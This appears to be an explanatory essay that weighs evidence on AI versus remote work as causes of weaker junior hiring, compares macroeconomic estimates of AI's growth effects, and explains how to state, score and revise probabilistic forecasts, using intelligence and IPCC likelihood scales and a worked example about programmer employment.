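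The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. Some of the difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, which makes job totals from different years hard to compare. The gap in white-collar industries therefore looks solid, but the evidence does not seem to support applying the 19% to all young Americans, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against.

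Employment in exposed occupations also moved unusually during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, which a return to normal can't explain.

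Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation flawed and suggest, as one alternative, the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the Stanford estimate. However, the sensitivity measure relies mostly on industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected software companies. Stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

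The timing also weakens the case that AI caused the gap. According to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*, only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, when the gap was already opening. 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* reports that the Stanford economists have since acknowledged that AI's meaningful effects may not have begun until 2024. If so, something else must have caused the part of the gap that opened earlier.

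### AI or remote work?

Lambert and Schindler found that occupations more exposed to AI also tend to be more exposed to remote work, which they measured by the share of an occupation's job advertisements that offered it in 2021 and 2022. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77. Financial analysts, for example, score high on both and carpenters score low on both. A study that looks only at AI may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

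Remote work could plausibly reduce junior hiring. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and both are harder at a distance. A firm that expects a new graduate to learn slowly has less reason to hire one.

Using 243 million hires from online résumés, Lambert and Schindler first estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately. In occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI, the junior share of hires fell by 1.3 points more than average. The corresponding figure for remote work was 1.7 points. When they included both in one regression, the AI figure dropped to 0.4 and the remote-work figure only to 1.4. They also found that, among firms with similar mixes of occupations, those that had offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

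Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adding Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own analysis. The estimated shortfall in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They concluded that differences between the datasets probably explain the disagreement.

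The results may also differ because the studies define "junior" differently. The résumé study classifies workers by their position and history, while the payroll study uses age, so a 40-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job counts as junior only in the résumé study.

Remote work is unlikely to fully explain why young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. The same pattern appears among jobs that mostly can't be done from home, including exposed ones such as bank teller, receptionist and bookkeeping clerk.

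Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work is better than their measure of AI. The first records what employers offered, and the second is a rating of what AI could do. When a regression includes a well-measured cause and a poorly measured one, it tends to attribute some of the second's effect to the first. They tested this by simulation and found that random error as large as the real variation would mislead them only about 5% of the time. The simulation doesn't address systematic error, which could arise if, for example, firms adopt AI in different occupations from those the ratings suggest. They say their results don't rule out a strong effect of AI.

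The Harvard economist David Deming favours remote work as the explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he reads Lambert and Schindler's chart as showing that the fall began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler themselves date the break to late 2022, so the chart is weak evidence for his view. Deming also suggests that remote work split junior jobs into separate pieces that a machine could process. If so, neither remote work nor AI would have reduced junior hiring as much alone, and there is no good way to say what percentage of the fall each caused.

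### Education, and the finding that would separate the explanations

Adjusting for education weakens the Stanford result more than anything else. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the shortfall halved, from about 18 points to 9. In the larger sample of firms that starts in 2021, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant.

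Which figure to believe depends on what education is a proxy for, much as the dispute over ideology and immigration research depended on whether to adjust for method. Adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, but the adjustment is needed if something else hurt graduates' job prospects. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) mentions the pandemic's disruption of their schooling as a possible cause. If that is the cause, employers should become more willing to hire beginners again as less affected classes graduate, even if AI keeps improving.

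Separating the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring requires records of which firms use AI, and for what. Researchers could then compare firms that adopted AI but kept everyone in the office with remote firms that don't use AI, a distinction the exposure scores can't make. If AI is responsible, the first group should have cut junior hiring and the second should not. The reverse should hold if remote work is responsible. If only firms with both made cuts, Deming would be right that the causes work together.

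Nobody has published this comparison on a large scale. ADP removes firms' identities from the data, so the Stanford economists could only compare states. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and it fell least in the states that use Claude little. But the states that use Claude most may also have more remote work. Even firm records wouldn't settle whether AI reduced hiring, because a company that already plans to hire fewer people may buy AI for that reason. A large employer could test this by introducing AI in randomly chosen offices first.

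*The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes the European Central Bank's judgement that there is not yet enough evidence to attribute the pattern specifically to generative AI or to remote work, which seems fair for now.

### One formula for growth, with rival inputs

Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists who showed that shared evidence need not bring agreement, proposed a simple way to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* uses the formula

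productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

where each task counts in proportion to its share of the economy. If bookkeeping made up 2% of all costs and AI made it 30% cheaper, the economy would produce the same output for 0.6% less.

Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI saves about 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so AI would cut their total cost by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a total gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He thought this was too high because the experiments had tested easy tasks, so he lowered it to about 0.53%.

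In the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, used the formula with inputs based on their own reading of the research. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. That median is a yearly figure, while Acemoglu's similar-looking 0.66% covers a decade.

Arithmetic shows which input matters most. The table changes one of Acemoglu's numbers at a time.

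| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| 4.6% | 100% | 4.6% | 0.46 points |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.29 points |
| 47% | 14.4% | 6.8% | 0.68 points |

If AI affects only 4.6% of tasks, it could not produce Aghion and Bunel's median estimate, even if it did those tasks for free. The share of tasks affected therefore explains most of the difference between the estimates. The weakest input to that share is the 23% figure, which comes from a study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. Nobody knew in 2024 whether the figure would apply to language models, and it rises whenever AI gets cheaper.

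Both papers are now out of date because their inputs describe the AI of 2023 and before. Newer estimates still disagree. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the gain at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in countries as exposed to AI as the United States. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise American output by 1.5% by 2035, or about 0.15 points a year. In November 2025 Anthropic estimated a gain of 1.8 points a year, based on the time its AI model Claude appeared to save in 100,000 conversations. It lowered this to roughly 1 point in January 2026 after accounting for tasks at which Claude fails. Anthropic sells Claude, and its estimate assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within ten years, so the estimate is closer to a measure of potential than a forecast.

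### What the formula leaves out

The formula works for small savings on tasks that people already do, but it doesn't count new tasks, because nobody can estimate the cost saving on work that doesn't exist yet. New tasks could add a great deal to growth. Most Americans now work in specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to research by David Autor and colleagues.

Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out faster research. Making a task cheaper raises output once, while faster research raises it again every year. Suppose research makes productivity grow by 1% a year and AI doubles the pace of research. After ten years, productivity would be about 10% higher than without AI, a gain about 16 times Acemoglu's estimate. The gain would be smaller if discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out.

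But bottlenecks limit growth, as they do in AI research. If tasks that account for 20% of costs became free, and every product still needed the same amount of every other task, output could rise by at most 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25).

That limit disappears if AI and robots can do every task, including research and building more machines. The economy could then add workers as fast as it could build them, and some models predict growth ten times faster than today's. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed these arguments in 2023 and found such growth plausible, but thought that nobody should be confident of it.

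These models are so uncertain because their results depend on whether people remain essential to some tasks and on how easily the economy can manage with less of whatever stays scarce. Past data are a poor guide to either, because no economy has come close to automating everything. Acemoglu's inputs are easier to measure, but he gets a narrow answer partly by assuming that nothing close to full automation will happen within ten years.

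### Why the gains from electricity came late

A technology can be important even when productivity figures are disappointing. The economic historian Paul David made this point in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when people were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machines in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

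A factory of the 1880s had one steam engine that drove every machine through long shafts and belts. Owners who first bought an electric motor often used it to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and move into lighter, single-story buildings. This required new factories and people who knew how to design them, and owners had little reason to abandon old factories that still made money.

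Firms may likewise have to reorganise their work before AI pays off. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that this reorganisation can make productivity look worse than it is. A company that spends a year redesigning its processes records the wages as a cost, but the statistics don't count the new know-how as output.

Early data therefore fit two very different forecasts. Suppose one economist expects AI to raise productivity by 1% in the end and to reach half of that in year 6. Another expects 10% in the end and half of that in year 11. If both gains follow the usual S-shaped curve and at first grow by about 65% a year, they look like this:

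| Years after the start | Small, early effect | Large, late effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 9.9% |

The forecasts are identical after three years and differ by about a quarter of a percent of output after six, which is less than ordinary year-to-year swings in productivity.

Electrification shows that a late surge is possible, but it doesn't show that AI will have one. David already knew how electrification had turned out when he chose it as his example, and technologies that never deliver much also begin with years of small gains. Anyone who says that AI's benefits are delayed should also say when to expect them. With the numbers in the table, the second economist could no longer defend her forecast if the gain in year 10 were still below 1%.

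## How to state a forecast so that it can be checked and revised

An economist who forecasts large gains from AI can learn that she was wrong only if she said how large the gains would be and when they would come. Many forecasts leave out one or both, and give the probability as a word such as "likely", which readers interpret differently. American intelligence agencies and the climate scientists who advise governments have had to deal with this problem because they write for officials who must act on uncertain judgments.

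### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". *Words of Estimative Probability* recounts how a senior State Department official then asked its author, Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

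He and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give such phrases fixed meanings. They began with eleven phrases, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so they started again with five levels. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. They reserved "possible", without any modifier, for events whose odds nobody could estimate.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted an agreed vocabulary. They said he was giving language a false precision, and that many readers would miss a careful writer's exact meaning anyway. Kent deplored the second point but admitted it was true. He gave up hope of getting the vocabulary agreed and settled for pestering his colleagues.

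A CIA survey of analysts and policy staff found that respondents disagreed more about the meaning of some probability phrases than others. About 80% of each group placed "unlikely" within 10 percentage points of the most common answer, 20%. For "serious possibility", only 49% of analysts and 55% of policy staff came that close to their group's most common answer.

### Two official scales

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies, now sets the kind of vocabulary that Kent wanted. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Directive 203, requires analysts who describe a likelihood in words to choose from seven levels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own seven levels, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*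 (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

| Directive 203 | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
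| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

The two meanings of "likely" overlap only between 66% and 80%. An event with a 60% chance is likely to an intelligence analyst and about as likely as not to a climate scientist. (In Kent's scheme, "likely" was a synonym for "probable", so it meant 63% to 87%.)

The scales also differ in structure. ODNI's ranges meet only at their edges, so an analyst who writes "likely" also rules out a 90% chance. The IPCC's ranges are nested, so a 95% outcome is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors who know only that the chance is at least two-thirds can write "likely" without claiming an upper limit. A reader who knows only one scale will misread the other, which is a good reason to print the numbers.

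Both bodies separate likelihood from confidence. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. She may also give a minister a 50% chance of resigning, based on one rumour, and have little confidence in that figure. A second rumour might change her estimate for the minister a lot, but another toss would not change her estimate for the coin. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them.

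Directive 203 does not define high or low confidence, although unexplained confidence has caused problems before. The National Intelligence University found unexplained confidence in the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, the flawed analysis that preceded the 2003 war.

The IPCC gives its authors more help. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence, on a scale from very low to very high, rises with both ratings. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two ratings, without a confidence level. In every case they must write a "traceable account" of how they reached the judgment.

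A high rating for agreement can be misleading. The teams that predicted children's grades agreed closely and were all inaccurate, because they had worked from the same survey. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly guard against this by calling evidence most robust when it comes from several independent lines of high-quality work.

In its 2001 report, the IPCC tied confidence to probability, so that "medium confidence" meant 33% to 67%. The 2010 guidance separated the confidence and probability scales, and the IPCC also used this approach in its sixth assessment, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024). *Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) reports critics' complaints that authors still applied the terms inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. In 2026 several researchers, including Mastrandrea, proposed an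 updated method for judging evidence on climate policies. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, want authors to base confidence on systematic reviews, which search the literature by fixed rules, so that another team could repeat the judgment.

Directive 203 is still on ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, but analysts may seldom use its probability scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst says that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited followed the scale. He proposes replacing its seven levels with four because, he argues, no one can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points.

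### Experiments on words, numbers and trust

In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues tested whether people in 24 countries, speaking 17 languages, understood the IPCC's verbal terms for probability. Participants read sentences from an IPCC report. Some saw only the verbal terms and could look up their meanings in a table, while others saw the numerical range beside each term. Participants generally took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but their interpretations were closer to the official meanings when the sentences included the numbers.

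A glossary is therefore not enough, yet Future Earth's *Medium confusion* complains that an IPCC summary for policymakers gave readers no numbers for its terms. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that readers may interpret the same word differently depending on how serious the consequences would be. They also suggest stating both the probability that an outcome will happen and the probability that it won't, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

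Researchers can test the former analyst's claim about five-point precision. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored. They rounded the forecasts to coarser categories, including the seven levels of Directive 203, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

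Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated when she says 78%, but she has to write "likely" and her reader takes that to mean 67.5%, the middle of ODNI's range. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.172 to 0.183. With four levels, the ranges would be wider and the loss usually larger.

The Brier score understates the harm of rounding forecasts of rare disasters. Rounding forecasts of 1% and 5% to 3% adds only 0.0004 to the expected score of each, but a government facing many 5% risks should expect five times as many disasters as one facing the same number of 1% risks.

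The tournament asked questions with clear answers, most of which arrived within about a year. Friedman and colleagues therefore refute the claim that no one can make fine distinctions about human affairs, but they do not show that anyone can make them about events in 2050. The former analyst also has a practical point, because a scale is useless if analysts ignore it. Analysts would avoid that problem by writing "about 70%", since they would not have to choose a level on the scale.

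Other studies from the same tournament tested ways of improving forecasts. Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course in probability and some to teams that shared information and reasons. Both improved accuracy (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). A later analysis of all four years found that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% (Chang and colleagues, *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, 2016).

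Although the teams succeeded, the IPCC's guidance warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. The team can then share information and still have a record of how much its members disagreed at the outset.

The evidence for frequent updating is weaker because nobody assigned forecasters at random to update more often. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who forecast 199 events over two years. Those who updated more often were more accurate, but that may be because they cared more or followed the news more closely. The size of the updates seems to matter too. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that the best forecasters made many small changes, while weaker ones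 tended to confirm their first answer or occasionally make large changes.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as officials sometimes fear. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020) reports their five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers saw a figure, such as an unemployment total, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that it was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust very little, and a verbal statement reduced it somewhat more. The experiments concerned present facts rather than forecasts, so they do not show how people react when a forecaster who gave a range turns out to be wrong.

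### Are numbers any use under deep uncertainty?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the tournament team with Mellers, argues that forecasters should state probabilities even for unique events, because nobody can score a vague forecast. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King disagree in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that people who do not understand a situation should first ask what is going on, and that giving a probability often hides the fact that nobody knows.

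At a meeting in 2011, President Obama asked whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. His advisers' estimates ran from about 40% to 95%, and Obama said the chance was fifty-fifty. Kay and King think he meant that he did not know and still had to decide, which they consider wise. Tetlock and Dan Gardner, in *Superforecasting* (2015), thought he had discarded information, since the middle of the estimates was about 70%. Bin Laden was there, but this does not settle the disagreement, because events with a 50% chance happen half the time.

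Whether 70% was the right summary depends on the reasons behind the estimates. If two advisers each reached 70% from separate evidence, the combined figure should be higher, as with the two heads in Aumann's coin example, but if both relied on the same report, it should stay at 70%. A president who hears only the numbers cannot tell which case applies.

Stating forecasts in words makes this problem worse. In *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2022), Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig found that people tend to average two numerical forecasts, but when two advisers both say "likely", people are more inclined to conclude that the event is very likely. Either response can be wrong, depending on how much evidence the advisers share.

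Some forecasters complain that published probabilities often come without usable reasons. A tournament may set 30 or more questions, which leaves little time for each, and forecasters are scored only on their probabilities. Readers then get an accurate forecast with comments of uneven quality. A short list of sourced facts and a simple model whose inputs readers can change would often be more useful. For example, the central date in Cotra's report on transformative AI may be wrong by decades, but she published her inputs, so later readers could find the incorrect growth rate and replace it.

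Kay and King's stronger objection is that a tournament can include only events that somebody has thought of, defined in advance and can settle soon. Being good at those questions does not help with an event that nobody has imagined. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock offered a partial answer in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), which suggests describing several long-term scenarios and then asking clusters of short-term questions whose answers would indicate which scenario was unfolding. This gives forecasters something to score while they wait, but it works only if the questions are informative. When forecasters who disagreed about AI searched for such questions, the best one they found was expected to close only about one-twentieth of the gap between their forecasts.

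The usual approach is to agree on a forecast and then choose the best plan for it. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* argues that this gives advisers a reason to understate their uncertainty and makes disputes over the forecast more bitter. Robert Lempert, a researcher at RAND, instead looks for a plan that does tolerably well across many possible futures, a method he calls robust decision making.

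Suppose a college wants to build a school of programming but cannot tell whether demand for programmers will grow or shrink. The table gives the college's gain or loss in millions of dollars. Regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the same future.

| Plan | Demand grows | Demand shrinks | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large building | +10 | −8 | 9 |
| Small building | +3 | +1 | 7 |
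| Small building with room to expand | +7 | −1 | 3 |

The expandable building is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is never far from the best. The college can now consider probabilities, which users of these methods generally leave until last. On average, the expandable building beats the other two whenever the chance of growth is between 33% and 70%. If one adviser says 45% and another says 60%, the college does not need to settle their argument, because both estimates favor the expandable building. It would need to settle the argument if one of them said 90%, because that estimate favors a different building.

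When more of the inputs are uncertain, analysts can use a computer to test a plan against thousands of combinations and search for the few conditions that best separate its successes from its failures. A related method starts from the point where a plan fails. Suppose a coastal defence will work until the sea has risen 30 centimetres. Planners ask how soon that could happen and how long a replacement would take to build, which may be easier to answer than how high the sea will be in 2080. The IPCC's latest assessment projects when the sea could reach particular levels, as well as how high it could be at particular dates.

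American states along the Colorado River, flood managers in New Zealand and the government of Costa Rica have all used such methods. This shows that agencies can use them for real decisions, but not that those decisions turned out better than the alternatives would have. Kay and King's objection also applies, because analysts still have to think of the possible futures, and they may miss one. The college's analysts, for example, might not consider that teaching could move online, in which case all three buildings might be a mistake.

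In a 2000 report, the IPCC published scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions but refused to say which was most likely. It thought any probabilities would mislead, because people react to what they learn about the future. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that users would then make up their own probabilities, with less knowledge than the IPCC had. He was right that someone deciding how high to build a sea wall has to judge the odds, at least implicitly. Refusing to give probabilities is easier to defend for emissions, which governments can choose to cut, than for the warming that a given amount of emissions would cause.

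A scored probability is most useful for a defined event within a few years, while robust planning is most useful for a costly decision whose best option changes with the forecast. Kay and King's question comes first, because someone has to decide which events and futures to consider before using either method. A single problem may need all three approaches, as the college's does.

### Rewriting a claim about programmers

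The claim "AI will soon replace most programmers" gives no date, and "replace" could mean that AI writes most of the code or that most programmers lose their jobs. The person who made it could therefore claim to be right under very different outcomes.

The forecast "AI could profoundly change programming in the coming years, although much remains uncertain" gives the reader almost no information, because no outcome could contradict it. It would hold whether programming employment halved, doubled or stayed the same. ODNI explicitly tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A forecaster with weak evidence can still name an event and use a wider range, or a probability closer to how often such events usually happen.

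The forecast below shows one way to do it. The probabilities are invented to illustrate the method.

| Part of the forecast | Entry on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Event | Average American employment of software developers and computer programmers in 2031 is less than half its 2026 average |
| How to settle it | Annual figures from the government's monthly household survey, available in early 2032 |
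| Probability | 10% |
| Range across models | 2% to 30% |
| Assumptions | The survey keeps comparable job categories, and nothing except AI could halve this employment in five years |
| Next review | 1 March 2029, or sooner if a listed observation arrives |

The forecaster leaves AI out of the event because the survey records who has a job but not why others lost theirs, so she lists the absence of other causes as an assumption. If a long recession halved the number of programmers, her event would happen, but the original claim would still be false. She should also say in advance what she will do if the job categories change, such as use the closest official match or cancel the question.

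Her 10% combines three models. A comparison with other large occupations, few of which have halved in five years, gives 2%. Extending recent payroll trends gives 6%. A model in which AI companies automate coding by 2028 and other employers soon follow gives 30%. She gives the first model half the weight and the others a quarter each. Publishing all three estimates lets a reader who trusts only the last model use 30%. As in a multiverse analysis, though, they come only from models she thought reasonable.

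She then lists observations that would change her mind, and by how much.

| Observation | Chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average employment in 2028 is at least 10% below 2026 | 25% | 28% | 4% |
| By the end of 2029, AI agents complete 80% of week-long tasks in unfamiliar company software, in an independent test | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| By the end of 2030, a randomised trial in large firms finds that teams with half as many programmers produce as much | 10% | 25% | 8% |

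As conditional forecasts must, the two in each row average her current 10% when weighted by their chances.

The employment figures come from Bayes' rule. She gives a 10% fall by 2028 a 70% chance if employment is going to halve by 2031, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the fall happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, which raises her forecast from 10% (odds of 1:9) to 28% (odds of 3.5:9). If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and her forecast drops to 4%.

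Suppose the 2028 figures show that employment has fallen by 3%. The forecaster follows her rule and adds a line to the log.

| Date | Forecast | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 10% | First forecast |
| 1 March 2029 | 4% | Employment fell 3% between 2026 and 2028, short of the 10% on the list |

The result also changes how much she trusts each model. Under the three models, the chance of a 10% fall was 10%, 30% and 50%, in the same order as before. Because the fall was least likely under the past-occupations model, that model's weight rises from 50% to 60%, while the weight of the automated-coding model drops from 25% to 17%. She also needs to update the other rows of her list. Success in the test of AI agents would now raise her estimate from 4% to about 7% if that test and the employment figures are independent evidence. They probably overlap, so her estimate should rise a little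 less.

In the log, the event stays fixed and only the forecast changes. If she later prefers a different event, such as a fall of a quarter, she should open a second forecast and keep the first. The revisions to *AI 2027* were hard to follow partly because the milestone and the assumptions had changed along with the dates.

In 2029 she can already score one forecast. She gave the 10% fall a 25% chance and it did not happen, so her Brier score is 0.0625. Someone who believed the original claim and gave the fall a 70% chance would have scored 0.49.

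Suppose the survey in early 2032 shows employment 20% below its 2026 level, so the main event has not happened. Her first forecast scores 0.01 and her revised one 0.0016, and their average, weighted by the months each one stood, is about 0.005. This is a good score, but someone who always says 0% would have done slightly better, so she would need many forecasts to show that she is well calibrated.

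If employment had halved instead, the first forecast would have scored 0.81 and the revised one 0.92. She could then have traced the extra error to the assumption in her record that a halving by 2031 would probably be visible by 2028.
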